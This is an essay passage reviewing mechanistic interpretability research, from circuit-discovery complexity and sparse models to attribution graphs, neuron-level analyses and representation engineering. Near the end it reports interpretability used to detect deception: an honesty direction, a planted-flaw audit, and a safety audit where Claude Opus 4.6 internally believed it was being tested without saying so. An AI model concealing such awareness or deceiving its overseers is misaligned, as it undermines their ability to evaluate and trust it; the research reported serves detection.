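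Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to many other questions that interpretability researchers ask:

| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| At most *u* units that reproduce the output on one input | NP-hard |
| At most *u* units that reproduce the output on every possible input | NP-hard, and probably harder still |
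| At most *u* units whose removal changes the output on one input | NP-hard |
| At most *u* units that, given their activity from input *y*, make the network treat other inputs like *y* | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit of any size for one input, and one unit it can't do without | Tractable |
| Units that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in another | Tractable |
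| Whether the output on one input survives the removal of any *k* units from a chosen group | Tractable if the group is small |

Finding a circuit that matches the model on every possible input is harder, because even checking a proposed circuit may take too long. A network with 100 inputs that are each on or off has about 10³⁰ input combinations. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that match a model in tests often fail on other inputs.

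Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't make the search much easier. No tractable method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or within whatever percentage the researcher chooses. This does not by itself rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the size of the smallest. The search also remains intractable for methods that use randomness or may fail on a few networks, and for shallow networks.

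The tractable versions of the problem are less demanding. For example, a researcher can find a sufficient circuit, and one unit it can't do without, by putting the units in any order and running a binary search. The behaviour occurs with no units silenced and fails with all of them silenced, so at some point in the order, silencing one more unit stops it. With 302 units, the researcher first silences units 1 to 151. If the behaviour persists, that point is in the second half of the order, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the point within nine tests. Ramaswamy calculates that about 40 would be enough for a brain with a hundred billion neurons. However, the circuit this method finds may contain many neurons that do nothing for the behaviour.

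A popular automated method for finding circuits in language models removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the model's behaviour barely changes. This is fast, but it can easily miss the smallest circuit. Suppose units A and B together can produce a behaviour, and units C, D, E, F and G together can also produce it. If the method removes A first, the behaviour survives because the second group is intact, and B can then be removed too. The method ends with a circuit of five units, none of which it can remove, although A and B would have been enough.

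Brains pose the same difficulty. Ramaswamy proved that questions such as which neurons form the smallest sufficient circuit have no tractable general solution, even for an experimenter with a complete wiring diagram or an exact simulation. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) found that finding approximate answers is also intractable. Experimenters reach a practical limit much sooner, because most animals have more neurons than seconds to live. A person has about 86 billion neurons and lives for about 2.5 billion seconds, so one experiment per second would not test every neuron even once. Computers can run many copies of an artificial network at once, which makes each experiment easy to run, but the number of experiments needed grows just as fast.

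### How hard are the networks that people actually train?

All these proofs concern the worst case. They show that no fast method works on every network, but a network that encodes a party puzzle may have little in common with one trained on text. People solve many NP-hard problems in practice because the cases they meet have helpful structure. For example, programs can often find a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, although this problem is NP-hard in general. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate several of the single-input problems into this form and use those programs.

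They also say their results should not stop people from trying to interpret networks. They consider worst-case analysis appropriate while so little is known about the structure of trained networks, and accept that some of these networks might be easy to search. But they think the evidence so far "speaks against this", because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't behave like the full model.

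This evidence is ambiguous because poor methods could give the same results even on networks that are easy to search, much as standard analyses did badly on the microprocessor. A more informative test would be to take trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, count how often a fast method finds the smallest circuit, and measure how quickly its success rate falls as the networks grow.

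Researchers also don't need to find the smallest circuit to explain a behaviour. Shiu's team identified much of the fly's taste circuit without ruling out that a smaller set of neurons would work. The proofs matter more to someone who needs a guarantee. For example, an engineer who wanted to be sure of disabling a dangerous behaviour would have to remove at least one unit from every circuit that could produce it, including backups that normally contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small set of units that does this is also NP-hard.

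### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing in AI Frontiers, doubt that anyone could reduce an advanced model's behaviour to a paragraph, because its weights fill terabytes and a paragraph is less than a billionth of that size. If someone could, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. They add that a shorter description leaves out rare cases that no simple rule covers, and that these are often the cases where a model is dangerous.

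The size of the file may overstate how much there is to explain, because some of its content may follow from simpler rules. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) compares two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any small set leaves out much that matters.

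Recognising objects seems to be more like Go. Researchers have compressed networks that classify photographs, but they can't easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed networks are no easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the world the networks learn about. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from a general principle, so any system that uses them has to store them.

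Lillicrap and Kording therefore propose describing how a network learns rather than what it has learned. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies the architecture, the objective (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) and the learning rule (how the weights change in response to errors). They recommend that neuroscientists focus on development and learning, since the human genome contains at most about six billion bits, much of it redundant.

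This kind of description explains why a network becomes good at its task, and engineers can use it to build variants. But it is short because it omits the training data, and it does not determine which mechanism the network learns. For example, Lappalainen's 50 models of the fly's visual system shared an objective and a learning rule, but some got the direction of motion backwards, and nobody could have told which ones from the training recipe alone. The approach is therefore least useful in the rare situations where two networks with similar training scores behave differently, which is where Hendrycks and Hiscott most want an explanation.

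Lillicrap and Kording's reasoning also casts doubt on the top-down approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering. But neurons may each be unique, and their connections reflect experience going back to birth. A rough model of a few patterns might still predict something like eye movements. But if most of the information in a network consists of many separate facts, no short description will capture all of it, whether researchers start from single units or from patterns across many units.

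### Does an explanation have to be short?

Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind an explanation of the whole model that ideally fits in a person's short-term memory. Few scientific explanations meet that standard. An engineer who wants to know why a chip adds incorrectly can examine the adder without thinking about the decoder, and can look inside the adder only if necessary. The complete explanation is long, but nobody has to hold all of it in mind at once. This kind of layered explanation works only if the system is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, as the chip is.

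An explanation can also cover a single behaviour. Someone investigating whether a model deceives its users doesn't need to know how it punctuates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose, since steering a model in a rough way takes less precision than guaranteeing that it is safe. They also note that zipping a file makes it shorter but no easier to understand, so length is an imperfect measure of how intelligible an explanation is.

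Lillicrap and Kording allow that future AI systems might understand networks that people can't. People could still test such a system's explanation by having the system predict the effects of new interventions. But they would not understand the network themselves, and they would have to rely on the system to identify which of its findings mattered.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask what has to be true for people to understand these networks. A network may use concepts that people don't have. People could learn some of these with a good explanation but might never be able to understand others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *alien concepts*. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts don't matter much. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within a certain class of complexity. In its weak form, they can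 understand most of it. In both forms, people may use whatever time, notes and tools they need.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if some version of this principle is true, but they don't argue that it is. They also leave it to others to define the class of complexity and to say how to measure "most". Until someone does, the principle is hard to test, because an optimist can always say that people need more time or better tools.

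Even the strong form would not answer the other two arguments. It implies that an intelligible explanation exists, while the proofs about circuits concern how long it takes to find one. "Sufficient time" could also be very long. Reading a terabyte of plain text at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take a person about 3,800 years.

### Networks trained to have few connections

Researchers can train networks that are less tangled from the start, instead of untangling ordinary ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

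They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right mark to close a quotation. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, holding every other unit at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. Removing just a task's circuit severely impaired the model's performance on that task.

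The circuit for closing quotations has only nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the model, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier in the text) uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value. The model then predicts a closing mark of the same kind.

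Another circuit shows that a short explanation can predict rare failures. To predict whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a model averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Suppose it predicts two when the average is above 0.15. A list inside another list has two open brackets, so after 10 symbols the average is 0.2 and the model correctly closes both. After 20 symbols, the average is only 0.1 and the model closes just one. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the complete model would make this error on long lists. Long lists also caused the error in dense models of similar ability. Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore wrong if they mean that compression always loses the rare cases. A compressed explanation can predict rare cases that follow from the mechanism it describes, but it can miss those that another part of the model handles.

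Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they explained for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day's work. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested a broader sample, without first choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule had to undo at least 75 per cent of the damage. Restoring the weight everywhere else had to undo no more than 25 per cent, and the rule could apply to at most half of the text. The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed on new text:

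| Model | Type | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' Python model | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Model trained on simple stories | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Same design, trained on simple stories | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, trained on varied text | Dense | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they differ only in whether training forced weights to zero. Sparse training made single weights much easier to explain, but at least 85 per cent of the remaining weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule. A rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Dense models may still have parts despite their low figures, because testing one weight at a time would miss a part spread over many weights.

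Sparse training clearly helps answer the argument from length when the aim is to explain one behaviour, but it helps less with a whole model, because the description would still have to cover up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

Sparse training also makes the search easier in practice. The main components of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a researcher could plausibly trace the circuit by hand. The bracket circuit has hundreds of connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without already knowing the task. Adolfi and colleagues did not settle whether their proofs extend to sparse networks. They examined limits on depth, weight size and several other properties, but not on the number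 of connections.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that these models will probably never match the most capable ones. Larger sparse models offer a better balance between ability and simplicity, but according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

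Gao and colleagues also tried to avoid this problem by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with added layers that translate between the activity of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar attempt on another task had a weaker effect. They suggest using a sparse model in this way to study one important behaviour of a large model, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining everything the model does.

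Other designs limit interactions more directly. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) discusses models that calculate each input's contribution separately and then add the contributions up. A reader can inspect each contribution alone, and such models compete well with neural networks on small tables of data. They do badly when the answer depends on combinations of inputs, as it does in images and language. Adding terms for combinations quickly makes the model unwieldy, because 30 inputs form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and about a billion combinations in all.

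Seet and colleagues also describe a method called brain-inspired modular training, which penalises connections between distant units. It made networks more modular with little loss of performance, but only on small tasks. They propose going further by building hardware on which communication between distant units is slow and limited, so that each unit has to do more by itself. Brains already work under a similar constraint, and Seet and colleagues concede that this has not made brains easy to interpret. They blame this mainly on the functions that single neurons compute, which don't match the ones people use in mathematics. If they are right, restricting connections would give researchers fewer interactions to trace, but each part could still be hard to describe.

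## Which of these lessons carry over to artificial networks?

Many of the problems in the brain studies arose because living tissue is hard to observe and alter. Most of these disappear in an artificial network, because a trained language model is a file of numbers that researchers can read, copy and edit. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, encourages neuroscientists to join interpretability research, partly because data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains. Other problems come from how neural systems are organised, and better access doesn't remove them.

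### Which obstacles disappear?

| Obstacle in brain research | In an artificial network |
|---|---|
| Most neurons go unrecorded | Disappears |
| Wiring diagrams omit the strength and sign of connections | Disappears |
| Peptides carry signals outside the synapses | Disappears |
| Every animal is different | Disappears for copies of one model, but not for models trained separately |
| Silencing one part disturbs the rest | Remains, but researchers can measure the disturbance |
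| Activity can carry information that nothing uses | Remains, but is easier to test for |
| One unit responds to several things | Remains |
| Many units share one function | Remains |
| The full account may be too long to grasp | Remains |

Better access is not enough on its own, as Jonas and Kording's microprocessor showed.

Artificial networks also lack the spatial layout that helps neuroscientists find modules. Long nerve fibres take up space and use energy, which probably favours placing neurons that work together close to each other, as in a face patch. In a layer of an ordinary artificial network, swapping two units along with their weights leaves every output the same, so researchers can't find a module by looking for units that sit close together.

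Some connections in a language model also change with the input. The model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and a block of neurons then processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total for each token, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The model's weights are fixed, but how much one token affects another depends on the text. This resembles the context dependence that Silberstein and Chemero described in brains, except that researchers can read the strength of each connection for any text.

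### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Amodei recounts that when Anthropic began studying language models in 2021, its researchers found that some neurons had an obvious meaning but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. They attributed this mixing to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping patterns of activity.

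For example, two units can represent three features, A, B and C, if each feature pushes the activity in its own direction, 120 degrees from the others. A later unit reads a feature by measuring how far the activity extends in that feature's direction:

| Features present | Activity of the two units | Readings for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
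| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If later units ignore negative readings, they can detect which features are present in the first two cases, though the readings are too low in the second. When all three features are present, their signals cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once, as is true of most concepts in text. Two signals mixed in two neurons, like the motion and colour signals described earlier, are easier to separate because there are as many neurons as signals.

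A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the separate features. It converts the activity of a model's units into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activity by adding up the patterns of the active features. In a common version, training reduces this quantity:

Rebuilding error + λ × sum of the feature values

λ sets how strongly training favours having few active features. In the example above, an autoencoder with three features could learn the patterns for A, B and C without being given them in advance. People or other AI models then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

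According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers can also manipulate individual features. When Anthropic amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

In March 2025, however, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott report in AI Frontiers that the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. This is a fair test of usefulness but a weaker test of whether the model has parts, because an autoencoder may divide harmful intent among many features, or miss it, even if the model represents it clearly.

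DeepMind's team has since moved further away from decomposition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues describe a shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them. Other teams still use sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic called them a valuable tool in its June 2026 *Circuits Updates*.

### Interventions that mislead

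Researchers can ablate any part of a model exactly, but the rest of the model still reacts. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda ablated attention heads. Later components partly compensated for the loss, by an amount that varied across inputs.

Compensation is less of an obstacle in artificial networks than in the mouse's premotor cortex, where experimenters had to infer it from several kinds of silencing. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to a model's score for the right answer, and a later unit that reduces overconfidence subtracts a quarter of that, or 0.5, leaving a score of 1.5. When a researcher ablates the head, the later unit no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 1.5. The researcher can then repeat the ablation while holding the later unit at −0.5, and the score falls by the full 2 that the head contributed.

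An intervention can also lead researchers to credit the wrong part of a network with a function, as The Transmitter notes in its discussion of the localization illusion. Suppose unit U is 1 for French text and −1 for English text but does not affect the output, while unit V affects the output but is always 0 for both languages. A researcher guesses that the sum of U and V carries the language, and changes that sum from its English value, −1, to its French value, 1, by adding 1 to each unit. Now U is 0 and V is 1. The output changes because V is no longer 0, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the model reads the language from these two units. Setting both units to 0 would reveal the mistake, because the output would stay the same.

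The Transmitter adds that researchers can sometimes change a specific output by editing weights outside the part that a localization method identified. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited part normally produces that output.

Researchers have responded with stricter tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) checked whether six published circuits preserved a model's behaviour, whether the behaviour was confined to them, and whether they contained anything unnecessary. Circuits built into a model by hand came close to meeting all three criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

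A circuit can also pass tests on one kind of input and fail on another. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, answered multiple-choice questions. They found components that seemed responsible, but Hendrycks and Hiscott report that those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. This suggests other parts of the model were also involved.

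A simplified description of a single unit or a whole population can fit one dataset and fail on another. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron fitted a clear pattern, but in a different collection of text the same neuron responded most to sentences of another kind. The Transmitter reports the same problem with summaries of a whole population's activity in a few dimensions, and the Donkey Kong transistor also illustrated it. Researchers now commonly test descriptions on new text, but this can only catch failures on the kinds of text they think to include.

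### Tracing the steps to an answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provided the best evidence of 2025 that researchers could follow a computation through a commercial model. The researchers studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It has 30 million features and was trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's neurons from the same inputs. For each prompt, the researchers added an error term wherever the transcoder's output differed from the real one, and kept the model's attention unchanged. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. This produced an attribution graph, which they simplified by keeping only its most influential parts and grouping related features.

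In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph describes the transcoder, so the researchers tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. Replacing the Texas features with features for California made the model answer "Sacramento". The model also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route explains only part of its answer.

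In another case, which surprised the researchers, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found planning features like these in about half of the poems they studied.

Some of the model's parts are nearly modules in the loose sense. When the model adds two numbers, one route computes the last digit of the sum and another estimates its size. For 36 + 59, the first gives a last digit of 5 and the second a total in the nineties, which together make 95.

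Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successes captured only a small fraction of what the model did. Anthropic's companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), reports a correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. But when the researchers altered the transcoder and the real model in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers.

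Shortening a graph also leaves out more of the computation. The completeness score measures how much of the input to a graph's most important points comes from identified features. In one example, a graph scored 0.87 with 236 points, 0.70 when cut to the usual size of 55 points, and 0.58 with 27 points. This supports part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression, although the short graphs were still good enough to predict the effects of many interventions.

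Multiple-choice questions, which DeepMind had struggled to analyse in Chinchilla, remained difficult. When Claude was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because B was marked internally as the correct option. The graph did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because this depended on attention, which the method takes as given. The method can also miss features whose inactivity matters. For example, features for "can't answer" are active by default and turn off when the model recognises a famous name, so a graph of active features alone can't explain why the model answered.

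### Do the neurons need untangling?

A transcoder adds its own errors, so researchers would rather study the model directly. In 2026 several groups found that they could do this with single neurons much more often than they had expected from the theory of superposition.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, matches verbs to their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, it should prefer "have" to "has". They scored a circuit by how much of this preference survives when everything outside the circuit is held at its average activity:

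Faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with nothing) / (preference of the whole model − preference with nothing)

Suppose the whole model prefers the right verb by 4 points, and the preference is 0 when the researchers ablate everything. A circuit that gives a preference of 3.8 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.95. The researchers also ablated the circuit and kept everything else. If the preference then falls to nearly 0, the rest of the model can't produce the preference without the circuit. A circuit of about 200 neurons did almost perfectly on both tests.

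Earlier studies had found neurons much harder to use, partly because they measured the combined output of a block of neurons, after a further set of weights had mixed the neurons' activity. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this mixing, which made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. When they also used a better method of estimating each neuron's influence, the circuits were as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features. They also found small groups of neurons for the steps of the Dallas question.

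Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay presenting a working hypothesis. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known tangled neurons, those in the image-recognition network InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99 per cent were after Cammarata made ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. Apparent mixtures often come from gradual growth. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

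In a preliminary audit of a language model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that about 90 per cent of these halves had one main role. The estimate depends on what counts as one role and how much weak activity is included.

Cammarata's colleagues tested some of these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity in the relevant parts of the model each time it ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then experimented on neurons and described them in words. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though random text makes this fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers ablated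 a neuron and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

These results come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a LessWrong post by inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 models need to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token. A full account of a single answer may therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron has a clear job. That would support the reading of "resist" in which researchers can find the parts but the account is too large to grasp.

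A neuron's effect can be clearer than the list of things that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that promotes the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

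Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. The facts are distributed across parts that still have identifiable roles, and the same may have been true of the maze habit in Lashley's rats.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, which has to carry information from many layers in limited space, but not in the MLP neurons, where it would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, researchers can study the neurons directly, but sparse autoencoders could still be the right tool for the residual stream.

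### Experiments run by AI

Labelling an attribution graph used to take a researcher one or two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe each feature and then group the descriptions, for about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. They tested this on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, using graphs of Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights. GPT-5 mini found a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of the questions. Suppressing this group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely.

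They also used the method to look for mechanisms that nobody had proposed. It labelled graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, another model selected ten, and the researchers judged two interesting. In one, the text described a highway that begins to follow "the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to name the Flathead River. As with the poems, it seems to have been preparing words that came later.

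On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to reveal the known structure. Patel and colleagues point out that their method ignores where features sit in the model and how they influence one another. It may therefore group features by topic when it should group them by the operation each performs. *ADAG* (2026), from Arora's group, addresses this by grouping features according to what influences them and what they influence. One language model then proposes a description of each group, and another scores the description.

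Automation avoids the months of work that the Chinchilla study took, at least for simple behaviours in small models. But it has been proven that finding the smallest circuit can be intractable, and automation doesn't change that.

### Do top-down methods avoid decomposition?

In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". That judgement looks harsh given the Dallas and poetry results, which were already two months old, and harsher still given the work of 2026, though much of that work concerns what researchers can understand rather than how useful the understanding is. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and which Hendrycks helped to develop.

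A simple version of the method starts with two sets of prompts, one that leads a model to answer honestly and one that leads it to lie. Suppose the average activity of two units is 3 and 1 for the honest set, and 1 and 2 for the dishonest set. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives 2 and −1, a candidate pattern for honesty. Researchers can measure how strongly this pattern appears in a new conversation, or add it to the model's activity to make honest answers more likely. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have made models more honest and harder to attack, and have removed dangerous knowledge from them.

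Representation engineering is still a decomposition, because it assumes that honesty is a part researchers can change without changing much else. If adding the pattern also made the model worse at arithmetic, honesty would not be a separate part in the loose sense. The parts are subspaces, like those Saha and colleagues removed from their networks. The main difference is that representation engineering usually doesn't explain how the model computes the pattern or how the pattern interacts with others.

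Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from removing layers is also weaker than it looks. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so the contributions of earlier layers remain when a later one is removed. A model made of fairly independent parts could therefore tolerate losing a layer. The experiments show redundancy or independence, and neither implies that single components are uninformative.

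A more serious difficulty is that researchers have to choose a concept before they can look for its pattern. Lindsey and colleagues say they work from the bottom up mainly for this reason, since a model may have learned mechanisms that nobody would think to test for. They regard top-down methods as complementary, because a simpler tool may be enough to test an existing hypothesis.

A newer method interprets whole patterns of activity without requiring a list of concepts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in ordinary sentences and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. During a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it hadn't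 said so. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked such findings with other methods. The descriptions are a form of decoding, so they can't show by themselves which information the model uses.

Amodei argues for interpretability as a way to detect problems in models. In 2025 he predicted that within 5 to 10 years researchers would have a reliable "MRI for AI" that could find tendencies such as deception or power-seeking. He also said Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models by 2027. His evidence included an exercise in which one team secretly gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the analogy favours their own approach, because a real MRI scan shows which brain areas are active without tracing a thought from neuron to neuron.

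Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved some way in that direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them, but now concentrates on nearer-term safety work and on describing models at several levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency and don't imply that models lack separable parts. But DeepMind and Anthropic have now both shifted effort away from complete decomposition.

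Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their methods could easily miss a problem in a model, so failing to find one would be only modest evidence that the model was safe. This limit on detection also matters for Amodei's goal.

### Five principles from neuroscience

Most of these disputes concern what a particular result entitles researchers to conclude. Hu and colleagues propose five principles for drawing such conclusions, based largely on mistakes that neuroscientists made and corrected:

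| Principle | Lesson behind it | What to do with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the choice of part as a hypothesis | Prefrontal populations carry information that no selective neuron carries | Compare neurons, features and larger patterns |
| Separate information that is present from information the system uses | Much of the visual system carries a picture's category, but only some of it predicts what people report | Remove the information and see whether later steps change |
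| Separate having an effect from having a particular role | Silencing Nif ruined a finch's song, but destroying it did not | Predict where, when and how an effect should appear |
| Work out how the roles fit together | Silencing one or both sides of the mouse premotor cortex revealed two linked stores | Disturb several parts and the paths between them |
| Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the parts | Different components can carry out the same algorithm | Repeat the tests on new inputs and models |

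They add that all these inferences depend on how researchers measure. For example, replacing a model's activity can give different results depending on the replacement input and how researchers score the output.

The explanation of the Dallas question meets these standards well. Researchers found the same intermediate step with transcoder features and with single neurons, so the finding doesn't depend on which kind of part they studied. Suppressing the step changes the answer, which shows that the model uses it. Replacing Texas with California makes the model answer Sacramento, which is a more specific effect than disrupting the answer. Suppressing Dallas weakens Texas but not the features for capitals, as the proposed organisation predicts. The step also appears in Claude, Llama and Gemma, and in nearly all of the 100 questions that Patel and colleagues tried. The Chinchilla circuit, by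 contrast, met the last principle less well when the format changed.

Few explanations of a model's behaviour have passed so many tests, and the principles don't specify how many are enough. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" that relies on human judgement. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) notes that the field has no precise definition of a valid interpretation. It proposes using the similarity of two models' internal activity to estimate whether they share an interpretation, even if nobody can yet say what it is. Researchers could use such a test to find mechanisms that recur across models before describing them.
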